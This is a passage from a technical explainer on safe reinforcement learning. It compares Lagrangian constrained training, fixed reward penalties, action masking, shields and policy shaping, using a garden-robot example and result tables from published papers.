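where J(π) is the expected return, as before, J_C(π) is the expected total cost per episode and d is the limit. If the garden's owner accepts one trampling in five trips, d is 0.2. The best policy within this limit crosses the bed on a fifth of the trips, for an average return of 6.4 (a fifth of the way from the gravel path's 6 to the 8 for crossing).

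Ray, Achiam and Amodei argued in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) that researchers should adopt constrained training as the standard way to state safety requirements. A designer may know how much safety is enough, but can't tell which penalty weight λ will produce it without running the training. Ray and colleagues also expected cost functions to carry over between tasks, since a rule against hitting people applies whatever a robot is building.

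Unlike a fixed λ, a limit also doesn't depend on the units of the reward.

### How the Lagrangian method adjusts the penalty

The most common method combines the return and the limit in one expression, the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ [J_C(π) − d]

For a given λ, the term λd is the same for every policy, so the policy that maximises L is the one that maximises the penalised reward r − λc. The training program repeats three steps:

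1. Train the agent for a while on r − λc.
2. Measure its average cost per episode.
3. Replace λ with max(0, λ + η × (measured cost − d)), where η is a step size.

λ rises while the agent is over the limit and falls while the agent is under it. λ never goes below zero, because a negative λ would reward violations.

Suppose the robot starts by crossing the bed on every trip, with λ = 0 and η = 1. Crossing the bed earns 2 − λ more than taking the gravel. For simplicity, assume that each round of training adds half this difference to the share of trips that cross the bed, keeping the share between 0 and 1.

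| Round | Measured share of trips across the bed | New λ | Gain from crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 2.4 | −0.4 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 3.0 | −1.0 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 3.1 | −1.1 |
| 6 | 0 | 2.9 | −0.9 |

In round 1 the cost is 0.8 over the limit, so λ rises by 0.8. In round 3 the penalty for crossing begins to outweigh the gain, but the robot changes its behaviour only gradually, so the cost stays over the limit for two more rounds and λ climbs to 3.1. The robot then avoids the bed completely, and λ falls by 0.2 a round until it drops below 2 in round 11. The gain from crossing now outweighs the penalty again, and by round 15 the robot crosses on 39% of its trips, nearly twice the limit. With these step sizes, the share of trips that cross the bed keeps swinging between roughly 0 and 40% indefinitely.

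The share averages 20% over a long run, as the owner wanted, but if training stops at a random moment, the robot may be well over the limit. Freezing λ at 2 wouldn't help, because no fixed penalty reliably produces a mixture of the two routes.

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, traced these swings to the update rule. Because λ is a running total of past excesses, it peaks only when the cost has already come back down to the limit. Engineers call this integral control, and when badly tuned it typically lags by a quarter of a cycle. Their remedy, also taken from engineering, adds one term for the current excess and another for how fast the cost is changing. In the garden, adding just the current excess to λ would shrink the swings by about 30% a round.

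On a Safety Gym task with a four-legged robot, this damped the swings and greatly reduced violations. *Saute RL* (2022) had less success with it, finding no significant difference from an ordinary Lagrangian method even after a lot of tuning. Two recent papers still propose new fixes for instability. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a more elaborate controller, and *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls instability a widely recognised problem even for methods with a single λ.

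### One weight for six robots

The best-known direct comparison with fixed penalties is in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018). Its algorithm, RCPO, trains on r − λc. The critic, a network that estimates the penalised return, updates fastest, followed by the policy and then λ. The policy is therefore effectively fixed while the critic learns, and λ is effectively fixed while the policy learns. Tessler and colleagues prove that RCPO settles on a policy within the limit, as long as the agent can't get stuck at a policy that breaks the limit and that no small change would improve. Stooke and colleagues point out that because λ changes slowly, the agent may break the limit for a long time before the penalty takes full effect.

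The first test of RCPO used a grid on which a Mars rover had to reach a goal, with more rocks along the shorter routes. RCPO learned faster and more consistently than a Lagrangian method without a critic. The test did not include fixed penalties.

In the second test, six simulated robots had to move forward while keeping their average motor torque below 25%, to make the motors last longer. The table gives the final reward, with the torque in brackets.

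| Robot | No penalty | λ = 0.1 | λ = 100 | RCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 94 (30.4%) | 17 (32.8%) | 12 (2.4%) | 73 (24.0%) |
| Walker2d | 3,364 (24.6%) | 824 (13.6%) | 266 (17.8%) | 592 (25.2%) |
| Hopper | 2,611 (31.5%) | 866 (15.7%) | 329 (14.3%) | 1,139 (26.0%) |
| Humanoid | 617 (28.6%) | 1,152 (28.5%) | 119 (30.5%) | 606 (24.3%) |
| HalfCheetah | 2,990 (37.8%) | −0.4 (13.9%) | −2.4 (13.9%) | 1,547 (26.7%) |
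| Ant | 1,313 (36.7%) | 1,012 (16.6%) | 957 (16.7%) | 1,032 (15.2%) |

A weight of 0.1 worked well for Ant, which met the limit and kept 77% of its reward. The same weight stopped HalfCheetah from running and left Swimmer and Humanoid over the limit. Tessler and colleagues also tried a weight of 0.00001, which was too small for every robot.

RCPO came close to the limit on all six, although it finished slightly over on three. On Walker2d, it lost more than 80% of the reward, even though that robot already met the limit with no penalty, so the constraint should not have reduced its reward. The fixed weight of 0.1 also did better than RCPO there.

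The fixed weights were very far apart, so RCPO may look better than it would against a careful search. HalfCheetah's torque fell from 40.8% at a weight of 0.00001 to 13.9% at 0.1, so a weight in between could well have met the limit while still letting the robot run. The experiment shows that an adaptive λ does better than a roughly chosen fixed one, but doesn't establish that it beats the best fixed λ.

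A finer search confirms that the right weight varies between tasks. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested eight weights from 0.3 to 1,000 in five environments. Agents kept more than 75% of their unpenalised return up to a weight of 1 in one environment, 10 in two and 30 in the other two. The search was meant to set an upper bound for an adaptive λ, so in this case the adaptive method still required a search in each environment.

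### Safety Gym and the more elaborate method

Before Safety Gym, researchers hoped to keep agents within the limit during training as well as at the end. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), from 2017, considers only policies close to the current one and picks the best of those it predicts will meet the limit. In effect, it recalculates the penalty weight from scratch at every update, which avoids the delay while λ builds up.

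Ray and colleagues compared CPO with Lagrangian versions of two standard algorithms, PPO and TRPO, on 18 tasks with three training runs each. They scaled the results so that ordinary PPO, which ignores the cost, scores 1 on every measure.

| Algorithm | Return | Cost above the limit | Cost per step over all of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
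| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

The Lagrangian methods removed nearly all of the excess cost but lost two thirds or more of the return. CPO kept most of the return but also more than half of the excess cost. Ray and colleagues rank any agent that meets the limit above any agent that doesn't, so they judged the simpler Lagrangian methods better, which surprised them. The Lagrangian agents also did better during training, where CPO should have had the advantage.

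This comparison didn't include a fixed penalty either. It settled a question about two kinds of constrained training, and later benchmarks have mostly followed the same design.

### Penalties on the average cost

Newer benchmarks do include "penalty methods", but most of these differ from subtracting λc at every step. Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization (P3O), for example, applies a fixed weight to the amount by which the average cost exceeds the limit, and nothing at all below it. If the robot crosses the bed on a share p of its trips and the weight is 4, its score is

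6 + 2p − 4 × max(0, p − 0.2)

This rises until p reaches 0.2 and then falls, so the best policy crosses on exactly a fifth of the trips. A fixed penalty for each trampling can't single out that policy.

P3O has a modest record in practice. Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues (2025) tested eight algorithms in *SafeOR-Gym* on industrial problems such as running power stations, managing stock and scheduling production. In the eight environments they analysed in detail, they counted how often each algorithm kept the cost below 25, and how often no other algorithm beat it on both reward and cost.

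| Algorithm | Cost below 25 | Unbeaten on both measures | Best overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 5 | 7 | 3 |
| CPO | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| P3O | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| FOCOPS | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| SAC with Stooke and colleagues' controller | 1 | 3 | 1 |

FOCOPS is another form of constrained training. TRPO-Lagrangian did best, but Lagrangian training wasn't enough by itself. The version using SAC, a standard algorithm that learns from stored experience, usually failed to meet the limit.

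In three of the environments, no algorithm came within 35% of the best possible reward while keeping the cost below 25. Two of these involve scheduling production in batches. If there isn't enough material for the smallest permitted batch, the plant makes nothing, so a tiny change in stock or in the agent's plan can switch production off. Ramanujam and colleagues think such jumps make both the policy updates and λ erratic.

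Penalties did better in another comparison. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey, 2025) also uses a fixed weight, but its method, IP3O, adds a small bonus for being under the limit. The bonus levels off as the cost falls further, so that the agent doesn't give up on the task to collect more of it. On simulated runners with a speed limit and on a second set of navigation tasks, IP3O had the lowest violations overall, ahead of two Lagrangian methods. On the Safety Gym tasks, it was slightly behind the best method.

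IP3O still needs tuning. Hazra and colleagues used a different maximum bonus for each of the three groups of tasks (0.5, 1.0 and 0.1). Lowering it from 0.5 to 0.1 for two of the runners raised rewards, but the agents often broke the limit.

Hazra and colleagues also give a theorem that IP3O has the same solution as the constrained problem if the fixed weight is at least as large as the best λ. The garden, where the best λ is 2, is a counterexample. With a weight of 4 and a maximum bonus setting of 0.1, the robot scores highest when it crosses on about 13% of its trips, because the bonus for avoiding the last few tramplings is worth more than crossing. The proof leaves out that a larger weight also increases the bonus. IP3O can therefore be more cautious than the limit requires, which fits the slightly lower rewards they report on the second set of navigation tasks.

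The most recent of these methods, CSPO, keeps the Lagrangian λ and adds a temporary boost whenever the agent is over the limit. To avoid overshooting, the boost is smaller when the cost is more sensitive to changes in the policy. Belouadah and colleagues compared CSPO with eleven other methods on nine tasks, with a cost limit of 25 and five runs each. The table shows the return for four of the tasks, with the cost in brackets. EPO is a penalty method in which a separate network sets the size of the penalty.

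| Task | PPO-Lagrangian | PPO with Stooke and colleagues' controller | EPO | CSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | 21.8 (22.0) | 6.4 (25.1) | 20.2 (24.6) | 23.8 (23.7) |
| CarGoal | 27.7 (26.8) | 6.2 (24.6) | 25.1 (25.2) | 27.1 (24.0) |
| Hopper | 607 (22.6) | 1,579 (21.4) | 1,340 (12.1) | 1,692 (7.1) |
| HalfCheetah | 1,841 (24.6) | 2,798 (24.2) | 2,102 (10.9) | 2,008 (15.5) |

CSPO stayed within the limit on all nine tasks, EPO on eight, and PPO-Lagrangian on five, though PPO-Lagrangian exceeded the limit only very slightly in some of its failures. On HalfCheetah, EPO got slightly more reward than CSPO at a lower constraint cost, but CSPO's results varied so much between runs that the difference may be due to chance. EPO also got more reward than PPO-Lagrangian at a lower constraint cost on Hopper and HalfCheetah. The controller did very well on the running tasks and very badly on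 the navigation tasks.

FOCOPS had the highest return on HalfCheetah, 2,871, with a constraint cost of 20.3. Hazra and colleagues had found that it had difficulty meeting the same limit on the same robot, although both teams took FOCOPS from the same software library. When rankings change this much between papers, they can't establish small differences between methods.

### When the average hides bad episodes

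A limit on expected cost allows a bad episode if enough good ones make up for it. An agent with a limit of 25 could have a cost of zero in nine episodes and 250 in the tenth.

In practice, an agent's cost also varies from episode to episode. *Saute RL* recorded the cost of each episode while agents learned to drive a simulated car to a goal. With TRPO-Lagrangian, the average was 16.7, but one episode in ten had a cost of 51 or more. With the controller from Stooke and colleagues, the average was lower, at 13.7, but the worst 1% of episodes had costs of at least 83, compared with 64 for TRPO-Lagrangian.

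The mathematical guarantee is also about the average, and it applies at the end of training. In the RCPO robot experiments, λ started at 0, so the robots first learned with no penalty. Even CSPO, which reacts quickly, took an average of 2 to 7 training rounds to get back under the limit on the three runners for which Belouadah and colleagues report this.

*Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively* (Jiang, Mai and colleagues, 2024) limits the cost of each episode by keeping a running total, like the robot's counter of tramplings. When the total goes over budget, the agent loses reward equal to λ times the total so far, and then λ times each further cost.

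Their example has two routes with a reward of 8 and a cost of 5, and a third with a reward of 3 and a cost of 3. The budget is 4. The Lagrangian method penalises all three, so the third route wins only when

3 − 3λ > 8 − 5λ

which means λ above 2.5. With the penalty on over-budget routes alone, the condition is 3 > 8 − 5λ, so any λ above 1 is enough. Jiang and colleagues expect the smaller penalty to help agents reach safe behaviour sooner.

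In the example, this also gives up reward if the designer cares only about the average cost. An agent that takes a high-cost route half the time has an average cost of 4 and an average reward of 5.5. Neither penalty favours that mixture, and an agent that always takes the third route gets a reward of 3.

As λ grows, the method rules out over-budget episodes, provided that some policy can avoid them. *Saute RL* similarly uses a penalty that is infinite in theory. In the driving test, its average cost was 0.22, and at least 99% of its episodes had no cost.

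In a grid with pits, the agents that Jiang and colleagues trained met the limit after about 1,000 episodes. Fixed weights of 1, 5 and 10 all worked, while 0.001 was hardly different from no penalty. A developer using this kind of penalty may therefore not need to find λ very precisely, at least in a small environment. On two Safety Gym tasks, their agent earned the highest reward of those that met the limit, but it also screened its actions by their predicted future cost, so the result can't be attributed to the penalty alone.

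### The access that constrained training needs

With constrained training, the developer does not need to know the reward's scale to choose λ, but still needs a cost signal, access to the reward and the ability to train the agent.

The Lagrangian method of constrained training uses a reward penalty whose weight, λ, changes during training. The agent learns from r − λc, or from separate estimates of r and c that the algorithm combines in the same way. The environment reports the reward and the cost separately. In Safety Gym, the cost is in the `info` record, which a penalty wrapper can also read.

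A developer can turn a penalty wrapper into a Lagrangian method by adding up the cost of each episode and updating the penalty weight λ after every batch. If the algorithm learns from stored experience, the program should store the reward r and the cost c separately, because an old penalised reward was calculated with an old λ. CPO, P3O, IP3O and CSPO use the average cost over many episodes when they update the policy, so the developer has to change the learning algorithm itself.

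Constrained training also still needs some tuning. In the garden, λ rises by 0.8 a round and passes the threshold of 2 in the third round. If all rewards were ten times larger, the threshold would be 20 and λ would need 26 rounds to pass it, unless the developer also raised the step size. Stooke and colleagues propose rescaling the reward and cost terms to avoid this.

Constrained training depends heavily on the cost signal, because it uses the signal to decide when to stop raising λ. If the program records a cost of zero for the half of trips the owner doesn't watch, the measured cost is half the true cost, so a limit of 0.2 lets the robot trample the flowers on 40% of its trips.

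Rare violations slow constrained training even when the program records all of them. On the row of stones, where the robot slips on 1 trip in 100, the penalty has to exceed 200. With a limit of zero and a step size of 1, λ rises by an average of 0.01 a round, so it needs about 20,000 rounds to reach 200. A larger step size makes this faster, but with a limit of zero λ can never decrease, so a few batches with unusually many slips can leave it permanently higher than necessary.

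## What changes if actions are blocked or marked down during training?

A penalty works only if it outweighs what the agent gains from the violation. A developer can avoid having to balance the two by leaving the reward unchanged and restricting which actions the agent can take.

The garden's owner could do this in several ways. With action masking, a program deletes the step into the flower bed from the robot's list of choices. With a shield, the robot chooses freely, but a separate program checks the choice and replaces a step into the bed with a step onto the gravel. With policy shaping, a program subtracts a fixed amount from the Q-value of stepping into the bed just before the robot compares its options. Subtracting 5 lowers that Q-value from 8 to 3, so the robot takes the gravel path, whose Q-value is 6.

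These methods have a clear advantage on the row of stones, where slips are so rare that a penalty for slipping has to exceed 200. Policy shaping only has to subtract a little more than 2 from the Q-value of stepping onto the stones, because the deduction applies whenever the robot considers that step, and a mask doesn't require choosing a number. But the owner has to know in advance that the stones are slippery. An owner who knows this could also penalise stepping onto the stones rather than slipping, and a penalty of 3 would then be enough.

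### How a mask works

Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, work through an example with four actions. A neural network gives each action a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of an action = exp(its score) / sum of exp(score) over all actions

If every score is 1, every action has a probability of 0.25. Suppose the agent picks the first action and receives a return of 1. A policy-gradient algorithm, which adjusts the policy directly, then changes the four scores in proportion to

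(0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25)

This makes the first action more likely and the others less likely.

Now suppose the third action is invalid. Before applying the softmax, the program replaces its score with a huge negative number, such as −100 million. The exponential of that number is practically zero, so the probabilities become 0.33, 0.33, 0 and 0.33. If the agent picks the first action again, the update is

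(0.67, −0.33, 0, −0.33)

The zero means the network learns nothing about the third action from this step, and the agent avoids that action only because of the mask.

Huang and Ontañón prove that this is the correct update for the masked policy. The mask either leaves a score unchanged or replaces it with a constant, and both operations are differentiable, as the policy gradient theorem requires.

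### Masks and penalties in a strategy game

They then compared masks with penalties in μRTS, a simplified real-time strategy game. The agent has up to 200 time steps to gather resources. It gets a reward of 1 when its worker harvests a resource and another 1 when the worker returns it to base. Each command names a unit, a type of action and details such as a direction or a target. On the largest map, this gives about 3 billion possible commands, nearly all of them invalid.

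Usually only the base and the worker can act, so a randomly chosen square contains a usable unit 12.5% of the time on a 4-by-4 map, but only 0.35% on a 24-by-24 map. The masked agents could select only valid units and targets, but could still get other details of a command wrong. The other agents had no mask and received a penalty of 0, 0.01, 0.1 or 1 for each invalid command. The table gives the average return over four training runs. The last column is for agents that trained with a mask and then played without it.

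| Map | Penalty 1 | Penalty 0.1 | Penalty 0.01 | No penalty | Mask | Mask removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 0 | 30 | 40 | 30.25 | 40 | 33.5 |
| 10 × 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 40 | 25.9 |
| 16 × 16 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 40 | 17.3 |
| 24 × 24 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 40 | 17.4 |

The masked agents reached a return of 40 on every map. The penalised agents reached 40 only on the smallest map, with a penalty of 0.01, and never averaged a return above 1 on the larger maps.

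The penalties stopped most invalid choices. On the 10-by-10 map, agents without a penalty selected an unusable unit about 193 times per game, while agents with any of the three penalties almost never did. But an agent can avoid invalid commands without finding a useful one. Huang and Ontañón suggest that the penalty of 1 discouraged exploration, much as a large penalty can teach the delivery robot to stay at home. The masked agents found their first reward within the first 0.05% to 0.08% of training, compared with 0.4% to 3.4% for the others.

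An invalid command in μRTS gains the agent nothing, so the original reward already gave it a reason to avoid such commands. The experiment shows that masks help an agent learn when useless actions vastly outnumber useful ones. It doesn't compare masks with penalties when a violation would earn the agent more reward, as crossing the flower bed would.

### What happens when the mask is removed

Without their masks, the trained agents kept some of their skill, but they selected an unusable unit between 81 and 166 times per game. Huang and Ontañón stress that these agents still did much better than the penalised agents, which is true on the three larger maps. On the smallest map, the best penalised agents had a higher return, 40 compared with 33.5. In μRTS a bad choice only wastes time. If each one damaged something, an agent trained with a mask would need to keep the mask permanently.

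Lassoued, Lier and Schwung (2026), in *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling*, address this dependence in factory scheduling. Their agent decides which job to process next, and the order of operations rules out many of the choices. Besides ordinary masking, they propose adding a term to the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce:

weight × total probability the policy gives to invalid actions

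In the four-action example, the unmasked policy gives the invalid action a probability of 0.25. Training can reduce the new term by lowering that action's score, so the agent learns to avoid the action without any change to the reward. Lassoued and colleagues intend this for the factory's permanent rules. They use an ordinary mask for machine breakdowns, because a breakdown is an outside event and the agent gains nothing by learning to avoid the broken machine permanently.

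The ablation compared training with and without a mask on a problem with 15 jobs and 15 machines. The masked agent improved steadily, while the unmasked agent's results fluctuated and ended lower. The ablation did not test whether the extra loss term allowed an agent to work without a mask.

The mask also has to be applied in the learning update. Huang and Ontañón tested a version that picked actions from the masked probabilities but calculated updates from the unmasked ones. It scored well on most maps, and on the smallest it learned to gather extra resources from the far side of the map, for a return of 59.6. But its policy changed much more abruptly between updates. On the largest map, this version took 49% of the training time to solve the task, compared with 18% when the updates also used the mask.

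### Why blocking only the final choice can fail

A Q-learning agent can also go wrong if the developer blocks actions only after training. *Deep Constrained Q-learning* (Kalweit, Huegle and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with two routes. The upper route leads to a fork, where one branch passes through an unsafe state and returns 3, and the other is safe and returns 1. The lower route is safe and returns 2.

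An ordinary Q-learner values the upper route at 3 and takes it. If a mask then blocks the unsafe branch, the agent still heads for the fork, because its Q-values include the reward from that branch. It gets 1, when another route would have given it 2.

Their remedy is to apply the mask inside the Q-learning target:

r + γ max Q(s′, a′), with the maximum over permitted actions only

The fork is now worth 1, so the agent takes the lower route. In larger versions of this example, Kalweit and colleagues compared the method with Q-learning with an infinite penalty for entering an unsafe state. Their method needed 25% fewer samples with one distracting branch and up to 90% fewer with ten. The penalised agent has to discover each unsafe state, whereas the masked update excludes the actions that lead there.

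They also trained a simulated car to change lanes on a motorway. The reward depended on how close the car stayed to its desired speed. It had to keep right when there was room and could make at most two lane changes in 10 seconds. To enforce the second rule, a network predicted how many lane changes the current policy would make over the next 10 seconds, and the program blocked actions that would exceed the limit.

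For comparison, Kalweit and colleagues sampled 50 sets of penalty weights. Every set produced a car that was either fast with many violations or slow with few. The car trained with the masked update drove close to its desired speed and broke no rules. A car that trained without the two rules and had them enforced only afterwards did worst and never changed lanes across ten training runs.

The comparison put the penalties at a disadvantage, however. They applied to every lane change and every moment spent outside the right-hand lane, although the rules allowed some of both, so no choice of weights could make them match the rules exactly. The search also used half as many training steps as the final runs. A separate check blocked unsafe lane changes for every method, so the results don't show whether penalties could have prevented crashes.

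Q-learning can use previously recorded data, so this method doesn't require the agent to practise on the road. Kalweit and colleagues also trained a car on about 20,000 steps from recordings of real German motorway traffic. In simulations with 20 to 40 vehicles, it did as well as the car trained on simulated data, but the two cars' results diverged in heavier traffic.

### Keeping a robot's movements within a safe range

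A robot joint can accelerate at any rate within a range, so a program can't mask its actions one by one. Kiemel and Kröger (2021), in *Learning Robot Trajectories subject to Kinematic Joint Constraints*, calculate the safe range before each decision and fit the network's output to it. The network produces a number m between −1 and 1 for each joint, which sets the acceleration:

a = a_min + (1 + m)/2 × (a_max − a_min)

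For example, if safe accelerations range from −2 to 4, an output of 0 gives 1 and an output of 1 gives 4. The joint stays within its limits whatever the network outputs.

Kiemel and Kröger allow only accelerations that leave the joint at least one safe choice at every later decision. This keeps the joint inside its viability kernel, the set of states from which it can still brake in time.

The method was tested on a simulated arm with seven joints, which received more reward the faster its joints moved. The "hard" penalty set the reward to zero whenever a joint exceeded a limit on position or velocity. The "soft" penalty gradually reduced the reward once a joint passed 50% of either limit. The table gives the average velocity as a share of the maximum, and the share of 1,000 trajectories with at least one violation.

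| Method | Velocity, 240 decisions per second | Trajectories with violations | Velocity, 20 decisions per second | Trajectories with violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe range | 0.91 | 0% | 0.88 | 0% |
| Soft penalty | 0.51 | 8.0% | 0.44 | 1.2% |
| Hard penalty | 0.71 | 52.7% | 0.58 | 41.5% |

With the safe range, the arm moved faster and more safely than with penalties. At 240 decisions per second, it came close to the best possible velocity of 0.92. Kiemel and Kröger explain that penalties distort the goal, because the arm learns to avoid limits that it has to approach to move fast.

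This applies to the soft penalty, which starts at half the permitted speed. The hard penalty has a different weakness, which is that it never makes the reward negative, so the arm loses only the reward for the steps on which it is over the limit. The experiments did not include a large penalty that applied only beyond the limits, which in theory need not change the best safe movement.

### Replacing an unsafe action

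A shield can work with an agent that sometimes chooses badly, but it affects what the agent learns. Suppose the robot chooses to step into the bed, the shield moves it onto the gravel, and the training program records the original choice. Stepping into the bed then appears to return 6, the same as the gravel path. The robot doesn't learn to avoid the bed, and will walk through the flowers if the owner switches the shield off. To prevent this, the training program can record the replacement action instead, or the owner can add a penalty for triggering the shield.

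*Learning When to Act* (Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues, 2026) uses such a penalty. Its agents balance a pendulum, a pole on a cart or a small drone. At each decision, the agent chooses a control input and how long to hold it. Longer intervals require less communication. Before each action, a program predicts the state at the next decision. If the prediction is outside the permitted range, a conventional controller takes over for the shortest interval, and the agent loses 100 points of reward.

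Haroon and colleagues compared this override with Lagrangian training. Both methods used the same prediction to detect danger. The table gives the average interval between decisions and the share of steps with the tilt outside the permitted range. The figures are for the best version saved during training, averaged over three runs.

| System | Interval with override | Interval with Lagrangian training | Violations with override | Violations with Lagrangian training |
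|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.385 s | 0.304 s | 0% | 8.0% |
| Pole on a cart | 0.308 s | 0.149 s | 0% | 0% |
| Drone moving in a plane | 0.281 s | 0.188 s | 0% | 35.4% |

The override did better on all three systems. By the end of Lagrangian training, violations had risen to 43% for the pendulum and 59% for the drone, although the pendulum's results varied enormously between runs.

Haroon and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the fact that Lagrangian methods control only the average cost. But they had set the limit at 0.01, and the drone went over it on 35% of steps, so the Lagrangian agent failed to control the average too. They used a different learning algorithm, SAC, on a more complex drone that moves in three dimensions. There the Lagrangian agent had no violations and an average interval of 0.31 seconds, slightly longer than the 0.30 seconds with the override. The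 poor results on the simpler systems may therefore be due more to that particular Lagrangian set-up than to penalties in general.

Haroon and colleagues didn't test the override without its penalty of 100, so it's hard to tell how much the override itself contributed. When they removed both, the average intervals on the three simpler systems fell to between 0.17 and 0.27 seconds. In the main experiment, the best agents triggered the override on fewer than 2% of steps, so they had mostly learned to stay within the permitted range.

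Haroon and colleagues describe the absence of violations as guaranteed by construction, but they prove only that, in a simplified linear model, the backup controller never increases a combined measure of how far the system is from balance. The tilt alone can still grow briefly. For the three-dimensional drone, even this limited guarantee doesn't hold at the shortest interval they used.

### Marking down an action's value

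Policy shaping began as a way to use human feedback. Earlier methods had turned a person's approval or disapproval into a reward. In *Policy Shaping*, Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013) instead treated it as a label marking the agent's action as right or wrong. They reported that their method, Advise, coped well with infrequent or inconsistent feedback.

The best-known comparison between policy shaping and a reward penalty uses a classifier in place of a person. For *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (2021), Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues spent six months labelling morally significant events in the source code of 25 text-based adventure games, in which the player types commands such as "open the door". In expert walkthroughs of the games, 17.2% of the actions that earned a reward were immoral.

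Their baseline agent uses a language model to suggest commands and learns a Q-value for each. For policy shaping, another language model judges whether a command is immoral, and the program changes its Q-value to

Q′ = Q − 10 if the model flags the command, and Q′ = Q otherwise

The alternative was to subtract 0.5 from the reward for each flagged command. Hendrycks and colleagues also tested both methods with perfect labels taken from the games' annotations. The immorality score is the total severity of an agent's immoral actions in an episode, with each action rated from 1 (such as trespassing) to 3 (killing a person). Completion is the percentage of available points the agent earned.

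| Method | Source of labels | Immorality | Completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | None | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| Reward penalty | Classifier | 2.15 | 3.68% |
| Policy shaping | Classifier | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| Reward penalty | Perfect | 1.26 | 3.64% |
| Policy shaping | Perfect | 0.13 | 3.52% |

With the classifier, the penalty reduced immorality by 31% and policy shaping reduced it by 39%. (Hendrycks and colleagues give 64% for policy shaping in their text, but their averages imply 39%.) Policy shaping had the lower immorality score in 18 of the 25 games. With perfect labels, the penalty reduced immorality by 60% and policy shaping by 96%. None of the methods greatly changed game completion, but all the agents played poorly and saw little of each game.

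However, the penalty was fixed at 0.5, while policy shaping subtracted 10 from the Q-values of immoral commands. If an immoral action earns 1 point, an agent with this penalty still gains 0.5 by taking it. The agents also sampled commands with probabilities proportional to exp(Q). When choosing between two commands that would otherwise have equal Q-values, one of them immoral, an agent that has fully learned the 0.5 penalty still picks the immoral one 38% of the time. Subtracting 10 instead reduces this to about 1 time in 22,000.

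Much of the gap with perfect labels could therefore be due to the size of the deduction. Hendrycks and colleagues didn't report results for larger penalties, so their experiment shows that a strong deduction from the Q-value beats a weak penalty, but not how it would compare with a well-tuned one.

Regardless of this choice of numbers, policy shaping has an advantage during training because the deduction works from the first step, before the agent could have learned anything from a penalty. Throughout training, the agents with policy shaping behaved immorally less often than the baseline agents. A developer can also apply the deduction to a finished agent.

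### Judging an action before the agent takes it

A developer who uses these methods needs a judgement of each action before the agent takes it, but doesn't need to change the reward or know its scale. In μRTS, the game's rules provide this judgement. Kiemel and Kröger calculate it from the position, velocity and acceleration of each joint, which is enough to enforce limits on movement but not to prevent collisions. The override in Haroon and colleagues' study relies on a model that is accurate only near a known balance point, so it doesn't extend to tasks such as navigation.

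A penalty can be based on what happened after an action. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a fundamental advantage, because some actions are immoral only because of their consequences. Opening a valve might be harmless in one room and flood another, and a classifier given only the text "I open the valve" can't distinguish the two cases. Their own comparison of the penalty with policy shaping didn't use this advantage, because both methods relied on the same judgement of the command.

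Mistakes in the advance judgement can also be hard to correct. Hendrycks and colleagues set their classifier's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 10% of the harmless commands in a test set. If a flagged command brings a deduction of 10, the agent will almost never try it, even if it is needed to solve a puzzle. With a small penalty, the agent could still use the command whenever doing so earned enough points. They also tried scaling the deduction with the classifier's confidence, but this raised immorality from 1.90 to 2.42 and lowered completion from 3.64% to 3.08%, because even harmless commands then lost some value.

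The program also has to leave the agent at least one allowed action. Kalweit and colleagues treated staying in the lane as always safe and gave the safety rule priority when their rules conflicted. The garden robot can stand still, but a drone in flight can't, so its developer has to supply a backup controller to keep it in the air.

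## What can be done with an agent that cannot be retrained?

A company that has bought a finished delivery robot can't retrain it, but may be able to change its behaviour by adjusting the probabilities from which it picks its actions, checking each action before the robot carries it out, or rearranging the garden. These methods don't change the reward or the robot's parameters. They can also reduce task reward a lot, sometimes far more than training an agent with the constraint would.

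### Mixing two sets of probabilities

Test-time policy shaping adjusts a finished agent's action probabilities while the agent is in use. The version that Mujtaba and colleagues proposed in November 2025 mixes them with probabilities from a classifier, a separate network trained to recognise one kind of unwanted action:

π(a) = (1 − α) P_RL(a) + α P_attribute(a)

P_RL(a) is the probability that the agent gives action a. For an agent with Q-values, it is the softmax of those values. P_attribute(a) is the softmax of the classifier's negated scores, so an action that looks like a violation gets a low probability. The weight α is between 0 and 1.

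Suppose the robot can cross the flower bed, take the gravel path or stay at home, and these actions have Q-values of 8, 6 and 0. A classifier that detects trampling scores them 3, −3 and −3.

| | Robot alone (α = 0) | α = 0.5 | Classifier alone (α = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross the bed | 88.1% | 44.1% | 0.1% |
| Take the gravel | 11.9% | 30.9% | 49.9% |
| Stay at home | 0.03% | 25.0% | 49.9% |
| Average return | 7.8 | 5.4 | 3.0 |

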